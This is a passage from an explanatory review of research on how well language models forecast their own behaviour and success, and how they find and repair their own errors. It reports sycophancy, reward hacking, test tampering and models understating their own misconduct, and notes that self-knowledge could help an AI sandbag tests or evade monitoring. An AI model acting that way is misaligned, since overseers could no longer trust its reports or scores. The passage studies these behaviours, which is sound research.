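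One evaluation tested how well a model could predict its own sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model answered multiple-choice questions in a range of subjects, and a simulated user then insisted on a different answer. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject, and separately asked it to forecast these rates. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if the forecasts don't indicate which subjects have higher rates. Llama-3.3-70B forecast a rate of zero for every subject, so it scored 0.

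These are the average correlations across the models and evaluations:

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
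| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact test items | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Plain self-reports were almost useless for predicting the models' behaviour. Forecasts improved to a correlation of +0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but the models did just as well (+0.28) when asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. The difference could easily be chance. Each model's forecasts about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). The models seem to have relied on a general picture of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest they learned this picture from text about AI assistants.

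Self-knowledge can only help with behaviour that varies from one model to another. The researchers estimated how much of the variation was specific to a model with this formula:

specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach, given the noise in the measurements. In the reward-hacking evaluation, an exam where the option worth the most points was one the model believed to be wrong, *r* was about 95% of *c*, so only about 10% of the variation was specific to the model. A model could have learned when it was most likely to cheat by looking at other models' results, which had a correlation of +0.89 with its own, compared with +0.02 for its plain self-report.

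By contrast, when models played an airline's booking agent and customers pressed them to break its policy, about 97% of the variation was specific to the model, so other models' results did not help predict a model's behaviour. Self-reports did not help either. They scored +0.01, or +0.11 when the model saw the test items. This result is less certain because it covers only seven conditions per model and the model saw only the opening of a long conversation.

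Models might also be able to predict their own behaviour better than their answers suggest. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique in which the respondent reports how many items on a list apply to it, but not which ones. This did not improve the smaller models' forecasts. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, improved one model's forecasts on one evaluation. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The distinction matters because an agent that knew its weaknesses but misreported them could still take precautions against them.

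### A bias in the model's favour

The models consistently forecast less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Across six evaluations of harmful behaviour, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they saw the exact test items. On a test of knowledge, they forecast higher scores for themselves than for other agents, so they were not simply giving low numbers about themselves.

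The models also had not correctly judged themselves to be better than average. Across all nine evaluations, plain forecasts about the model fell 19 points below its measured rates, while forecasts about agents in general fell only 7 points below them. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison after seeing their test results, so the finding is less secure than the ones they had specified in advance.

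Models often treated "would you?" as a question about their principles, answering "I would not" and forecasting a rate of exactly zero. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model would estimate a frequency, for example by reasoning that training makes assistants defer to confident users. Describing the misconduct more plainly could strengthen the denial. When the researchers explained that the reward-hacking test counted how often a model picked a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%.

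This is a problem for the argument that a capable AI will avoid known failures. The argument depends on a clear description of a failure serving as a warning, but here the description made two models less likely to expect that they would fail that way. A model could reduce the bias by assuming that it behaves like other AI agents, and on average it would lose no accuracy.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

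Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models narrower questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a particular change to a prompt would change their answer. One example used a simple mathematics problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts, yet it predicted that the addition would not change its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same prediction, although it answered 622 all ten times.

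Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error on a puzzle that came with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It did not follow the instruction in any of its five attempts, but predicted that the instruction would affect its answer more than any other part of the prompt. It may have based this prediction on what the instruction required instead of on what it would do.

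The benchmark has nine kinds of question, and its main measure corrects for easy guesses:

skill = score − score of the best fixed guess

If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 0.95 by always forecasting "no change". Its skill would then be zero, because skill is the score minus what the best fixed guess would get. For a model whose answers change half the time, a fixed guess scores only 0.5, so a score of 0.7 would give it a skill of 0.2.

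DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models tested, at +0.147. The scale nominally runs to 1, but skill cannot exceed 0.5 on yes-or-no questions because a fixed guess always scores at least 0.5 on them. The models were therefore closer to the practical limit than the nominal scale implies, but they still had plenty of room to improve. Skill also varied by task and did not always rise with general ability.

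Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct forecasts. This raised average skill in all three model families they trained, with some improvement on kinds of question the models had not been trained on. Training on long conversations helped GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B but made Qwen3-8B worse.

### Introspection and training on a model's own record

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that Binder's group defined introspection as this kind of advantage over an equally informed outsider. If both models have the same evidence, an advantage suggests that the first can draw on information about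 itself that the records do not contain.

Later results have been mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that each model could learn to forecast the other's behaviour as well as the other forecast its own. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen could beat Llama at forecasting Llama's behaviour, although one other pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one kind of question. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a 2025 experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements tracked the probabilities it gave to the sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

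An agent could avoid a failure without private access to its own workings by learning its habits from a record of its past behaviour. But someone has to compile that record, and it always describes an earlier version of the model.

Training a model on a record of its past behaviour can change that behaviour and make the record out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on how often they had answered yes to various kinds of question. The models got better at forecasting their own answers, but the training also changed how they answered. Suppose a model gives in to 40 out of 100 users who push back, and its developers train it to forecast 40. If the same training makes it give in to only 25, the forecast will be too high.

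Training changed some models' behaviour much more than others'. It shifted the bias towards answering yes by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B but only 5 in Gemma-4-31B. Developers could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, though this might change the behaviour further. The problem is not always serious. When Zeng and colleagues updated the correct answers during training to match the model's current behaviour, this did not significantly change the results.

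The improvements were also narrow. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its plain forecasts of its general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt already contains information about the coming response, but does not represent how often the model would do something across hundreds of situations. They have not tested this hypothesis. If it is right, it will be harder to teach an agent that it tends to tamper with tests after repeated failure than to teach it to predict its next move.

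### Calibration and discrimination

A model's forecasts of its own success can be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, without showing which tasks it will complete. That takes discrimination, the separate ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail.

One measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group tasks by the model's stated confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the success rate in each group. They average these gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that the model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

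Suppose the billing agent attempts ten repairs. It gives five of them a 90% chance and completes three, and it gives the other five an 80% chance and completes one. Its calibration error is

½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.45

The agent's four successes and six failures form 24 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs and the two are tied in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. This agent is badly overconfident, but its forecasts would still help someone decide which repairs to give it. An agent with the same results that forecast 40% for every repair would have a calibration error of zero, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between repairs.

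A real model produced a similar pattern on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They later removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model's average estimate of its chance of solving each of the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

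The model's calibration error was 0.513, but its AUROC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated highest.

Solving nine open research problems is impressive. The way the model chose its problems may also have made it look more overconfident than it usually is. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems it rates above 50% will include many whose chances it has overestimated, and it never gave a forecast below 50% in this study. But a lack of time does not explain the gap between its forecasts and its results, because it had about three weeks to work on problems it had expected to settle in one or two sessions.

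### Confidence before, during and after a task

Overconfidence also appears when researchers choose the tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers had switched off the models' separate reasoning stage so that the models could not solve a problem before forecasting, which may have made the forecasts worse than in normal use.

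The researchers next gave ten models 499 longer software tasks and asked for a new forecast after every action. Most models' forecasts did not improve as they learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to complete. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that used a separate reasoning stage did no better than the others.

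Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different trend on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model read the agent's work at several points and estimated its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But its estimates fell by similar amounts whether the agent succeeded or failed.

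Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate observer. A simple rule such as "stop and ask for help if confidence drops" would not have worked well for these Claude models in either study, since their confidence often moved the same way on good and bad runs. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early forecasts predicted the outcome of long tasks poorly. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. Forecasts at the final step were better calibrated but still much too high.

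Kaddour and colleagues also compared the model's forecasts before it started work with its forecasts about the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In an ordinary review, they asked the model whether the patch was correct. In a more critical review, they told it to search for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work began | Forecast after ordinary review | Forecast after search for bugs |
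|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the patch did not help the models tell success from failure. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before work began than after an ordinary review, though the differences could be due to chance. On one task, one model estimated a 45% chance of success because an agent would need to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser engine. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

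### What overconfidence costs

Suppose submitting a working patch pays 1 and submitting a faulty one costs 1. If the patch works with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

An agent should therefore submit if *p* is above 50%. After an ordinary review, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of its success was 77%, which implies a payoff of +0.54 per task. Its actual success rate was 22%, so the payoff would be −0.56.

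Searching for bugs first brings Gemini's average forecast down to 62%, but this is still above 50%, so on the average task it would submit anyway and lose just as much. GPT-5.2-Codex would also go on submitting. For Claude Opus 4.5, the forecast falls to 47%, just low enough to change the decision. (Individual forecasts vary around these averages, so a real agent would submit some patches and hold back others.)

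An agent needs more confidence before it acts when failure does more harm. If a faulty patch carries a penalty of *c*, the agent should submit only if *p*, the probability that the patch is correct, is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Gemini's ordinary forecast would just exceed this, and at its actual success rate it would lose an expected 2.12 per task by submitting. Its forecast after a search for bugs would fall well below the threshold, so the search would prevent this loss.

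With calibration alone, Gemini would know only that each patch had a 22% chance of working, so it would submit none and break even. To make a profit, it would need discrimination, the ability to tell which patches worked. A perfect judge would submit only those patches and earn an average of 0.22 per task. Gemini's AUROC after an ordinary review was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so its forecasts gave it almost no help in identifying the working patches.

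Barkan and colleagues similarly offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, so accepting every one would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would accept only the contracts it could complete and average 50 cents per offer. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next.

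Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut the share it accepted to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its decisions and kept earning about nothing. Sonnet remained overconfident and got no better at telling which tasks it could do, so its profits rose mainly because it became more cautious. Refusing contracts at random would have earned nothing, so Sonnet must already have had some ability to identify the ones it would fail.

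All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, so better forecasts should lead fairly directly to better decisions about when to act. Their stated confidence also seems to reflect something that guides what they do, unlike the disapproval of cheating that many agents express and then ignore.

### What improves the forecasts

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers that searched for bugs gave the best-calibrated forecasts. One failed patch for a library catalogue added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the change looked reasonable. The reviewer that searched for bugs found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

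But part of the improvement came from lowering forecasts for all patches. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 percentage points for working patches and 12 for faulty ones, so searching for bugs barely helped it tell them apart. A standard statistical correction, which adjusts forecasts to match known results, reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the search reduced it only to 0.30. With the search, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its forecasts by 8 points for working patches and 16 for faulty ones, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. These two models may have been finding real faults, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Each bug-finding review also cost 52 cents instead of 23, and an agent that finds a fault may not be able to repair it.

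Developers can also train a model to give accurate forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small model carried out multi-step tasks in a simulated environment, stating its confidence at each step. When the task ended, each statement earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)<sup>2</sup>

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is 30%, a model that says 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that says 80% earns 0.54.

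Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the model worse at the tasks. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent would need that skill to abandon a failing approach and start again. Hathidara used a model with only seven billion parameters, and larger agents on more varied work may respond differently.

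All of these improvements, apart from Sonnet's growing caution, relied on someone else to choose a better prompt, collect results or design a reward. Barkan and colleagues add that better forecasts could also help an AI with harmful aims. To hide its abilities by getting a particular low score on a test, such an AI would need to know which questions it could answer. If it were overconfident, it would miss its target, and people might notice. The same skill would help it judge whether an attempt to evade monitoring was likely to succeed.

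### Whether newer models do better

On the short programming problems set by Barkan and colleagues, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling the problems they would solve from those they would fail, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Results from 2026 are also uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored each model by the average squared difference between its confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

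Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each scoring 0.103. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones from the same generation, and within the GPT-5 family, more reasoning usually helped. But five models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst by far, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. These results show that some models can state their confidence well on short questions, but an agent deciding whether to start a long task faces a harder problem.

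Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models predict their own behaviour better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the average correlation between plain self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three larger models than for the smaller ones, and the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for a modest gain or a modest loss. In certain other evaluations, some of the larger models never misbehaved, so there was no variation to predict. The lack of misbehaviour could reflect real progress, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

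*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared how well GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, and much smaller models predicted their own success on agent tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, by 38. On a harder set, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points.

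On the easier set, GLM-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its actual success rate than Qwen3.5-9B's were, mainly because GLM-5.2 completed 73% of the tasks and Qwen completed 42%. GLM-5.2 forecast slightly more success, averaging about 86% against about 80% for Qwen (each figure is the model's actual success rate plus the gap between its forecast and that rate). Greater ability can therefore reduce overconfidence on a fixed set of tasks without making a model any better at recognising its limits. The overconfidence may return when people give the model harder work, as they tend to do with each new generation.

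On one task from the harder set, both models predicted an 88% chance that they would succeed. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

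## How well models find and repair their own errors

An agent that predicts its success badly could still do good work if it caught its mistakes afterwards. Suppose the billing agent has changed the due date in a test from 30 March to 31 March. To fix this without help, it must notice that something is wrong (detection), trace the fault to that edit (location), and restore the date without breaking anything else (repair). The argument about known failures depends on recognition, which here means detection and location together.

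Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises an answer using only its own reasoning to find errors. A company can instead give the agent outside help, such as tests, a calculator, a human reviewer or another model. An agent with good tests may correct its work even if it judges that work poorly.

### What a review does to accuracy

A review can do harm, because a model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Let *p* be the model's initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

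*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then reviews its answers, repairing 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 6% of the right ones. It repairs 40 answers and spoils 48, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. A weaker model with the same two rates that starts with 500 right answers repairs 100 and spoils 30, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 57%. The two models review equally well, but the more accurate one has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

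*Confidence v.s. Critique*, a paper from 2024, proposed measuring these two abilities separately. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows how quickly the requirement for a gain rises with accuracy:

*r* > *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. If the 95% model spoils 1% of its right answers, it has to repair more than 19% of its wrong ones to raise its accuracy. If it spoils 6%, its accuracy falls even if it repairs every wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

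Repeating the review does not remove the problem. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if *r* and *d* stay constant, accuracy approaches *r*/(*r* + *d*) from any starting point. With the rates above, this limit is about 0.77, so the model that began at 0.5 improves and the one that began at 0.8 gets worse. The formula closely matched the accuracy they measured when they asked real models the same question over five rounds.

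The rates may change between rounds, however. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognising their remaining right answers over successive rounds. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), revisions after the first added almost nothing.

### The early evidence against self-correction

Much of the scepticism about self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on the mathematics, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions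 often look relevant, so asking a model to look for problems in its answer may push it towards a wrong option.

GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right at first and 183 after reviewing its answers once. Reitich worked out that it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since only nine were wrong to begin with. In another run, Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop the review whenever GPT-4 was right. It then reached 195, so it repaired four of its nine errors and spoiled no right answers. GPT-4 could fix some of its mistakes but could not reliably tell which answers needed fixing.

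Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had been more positive. Some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. Another had given the model a poor initial instruction. A clearer instruction raised the first-attempt score on that study's writing task to 81.8, and having the model review its work then lowered the score to 75.1. Debate between copies of a model improved mathematics scores to 83.0%, but a majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

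*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where a model can check each part of its answer separately. Models also succeeded when they had reliable outside feedback or a large amount of training in correction. The survey found that the main difficulty was producing feedback, as models struggled to say what was wrong. The models it covered are now several generations old.

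### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even clear ones, but could correct them once the researchers supplied the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble finding the first error in a solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with. But *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* found that models could locate their own errors when they wrote their reasoning as a series of separate thoughts.

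A model that is told its answer is wrong only has to repair the error, not detect it. When *Reflection or Re-Generation?* told five models which of their answers were wrong, their accuracy was between 1.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than after an unaided review. Some of this gain may require no understanding of the error, because the questions had four options, and a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed would correct a third of its wrong answers on average.

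*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured how well three models find and repair their own errors on 500 of the harder school mathematics problems. For each model, the table covers only the problems it got wrong at first.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors | Errors detected | Errors repaired in one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
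| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

The most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from misunderstanding the problem or faulty logic. But the models classified these errors themselves, and models that often miss their mistakes may also misclassify them.

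The paradox is based on little data. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, so its true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. Li tested the models only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have a perfect detection rate, and the results do not measure how often a review would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

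Even without a paradox, DeepSeek had less to gain than GPT-3.5 from repairing its errors, because it made only 30. Repairing all of them would have added 6 percentage points of accuracy, and the 5 it did repair added 1. GPT-3.5's 45 repairs added 9 percentage points.

Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its errors but repaired 43, so it must have fixed at least 28 that it did not recognise when asked. It may have done this by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. An agent can therefore sometimes repair a failure without recognising it, but then it would have nothing to report to its user and no reason to take precautions next time.

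Li also asked each model to locate its error and then gave it that location as a hint. The share of errors repaired fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude. Li concludes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. The results are compatible with the earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues, who gave models the true location of the error, because a model's own hint may point to the wrong place.

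### Errors that models correct only in other people's work

A model may be able to correct an error and still leave it alone when the error appears to be its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message said that 1 + 1 was 3. In the other, the model's own reply already said so, and the model continued from there. Tsui measures the difference with this formula:

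blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply)/(accuracy after the same error from the user)

A blind spot of 0% means that the model recovers from an error equally often whether or not the error is in its own reply, and 100% means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average blind spot across 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

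Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could usually correct these errors when prompted to look again. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People prefer polished answers, and a typical example in several popular training sets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 passages with many self-corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school mathematics, it then reached the right answer 36.3% of the time after an error in its own reply and 55.6% of the time after one from the user, which is a blind spot of about 35%, down from 97%.

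These figures do not measure how often models overlook their own errors in normal use, because the errors were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared to come from someone else, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they knew enough to catch at least that many. They missed the rest whether the mistakes appeared to be their own or someone else's, and for many of those, the apparent source may not have been the main obstacle.

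In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in agents that write private notes as they reason. They planted a false claim in the notes, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and selected problems where the agent carried on without correcting it. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the claim word for word as a message from the user, a result from a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

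The most effective of these labels raised the rate at which agents identified and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on mathematics rose from 53% to 93%. Repeating the claim in the agent's own notes hardly helped, so the improvement was not simply due to reminding the agent of the claim. Warning the agent that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help either, and it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 17% to 3%.

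Relabelling had no clear effect on the final answers, because agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. With only 30 problems in each setting, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It is better evidence that agents fail to report their errors than that they fail to overcome them. A failure to report can still matter, since the billing company would want to know that its agent had altered a test. But to use relabelling, a developer would first need to locate the false claim, which models often find difficult.

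An external label does not always make a model sceptical. Qwen normally accepted a false claim from its memory 3.3% of the time, but it did so 70% of the time when instructed to treat the memory as true without checking it.

### Tasks on which review helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared five more recent models across several kinds of task. One was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model has to choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. The researchers also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Their counts give the following repair rates (*r*) and spoiling rates (*d*) for satisfiability and for BBEH's multiple-choice questions:

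| Model | Satisfiability: accuracy | *r* | *d* | BBEH: accuracy | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
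| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

Without outside help, the models repaired at least half of their errors on satisfiability problems and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. On BBEH, two of them changed more than a third of their right answers to wrong ones and ended up slightly worse. Gemini 3 Pro gained the fewest points on satisfiability only because it started with so few errors, all of which it corrected.

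Given these results, the broad claim that models cannot correct themselves is out of date. Averaged over the five models, review improved performance on every benchmark. But the study did not compare review with a vote among several fresh answers, so some of the gain may come just from having another attempt. The study also found one case of excessive revision, in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its original clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

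Prohibiting a specific act reduced cheating more than warning about flaws in the data did. The same difference between easy and hard checks may help explain why.

### Explaining an error without avoiding it

Some models can explain their errors in detail after someone points them out, but that doesn't show that they would avoid making them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and several models usually attributed this answer to an adult. Lee then revealed the true ages and asked each model to explain its choices.

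DeepSeek V4 sounded the most self-critical, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. But when it saw the answers without extra context, it matched only 23% of them correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% correctly and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 explanations.

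The study shows that a model can describe an error well and still be bad at the judgement that leads to it. It doesn't show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its explanations, because each session began without memory of the others and so gave it no chance to learn.

Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing whether foresight helps. Before some sessions, Lee told the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. This hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek, which could describe the mistake afterwards, showed no detectable change, with 23% accuracy without the hint and 18% with it. The experiment used only three pieces of writing, so it cannot show how often models that can describe a mistake fail to benefit from a warning about it.

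Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether a model's own diagnosis would help it on a second attempt. They showed small models their faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. Each model then tried the question again with its hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Useful and useless hints shared most of their key terms, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. The largest of these models had eight billion parameters, so more capable ones may write better hints. But asking the larger agents in the data experiment by Prasad and colleagues to judge each experiment's validity made almost no difference to cheating.

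### Training models to correct themselves

Training can change both rates in the formula. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that repaired about 10% of its wrong answers to mathematics problems and spoiled 30% of its right ones, so review lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it repaired 14.5% and spoiled 2.3%, and review raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of review improved mostly because the model spoiled fewer right answers.

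Simpler methods had not worked well. When the researchers trained a model to imitate recorded corrections, it became better at fixing the errors in those recordings but worse at fixing the new errors it made itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give the best answer it could at the first attempt and then leave it almost unchanged. Their solution was to train the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's answers. They then trained both attempts together, adding a bonus to the reward for the second:

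bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

The positive number α sets the size of the bonus. The model gets extra reward for correcting a wrong answer, a penalty for making a right answer wrong, and no bonus for leaving the result unchanged.

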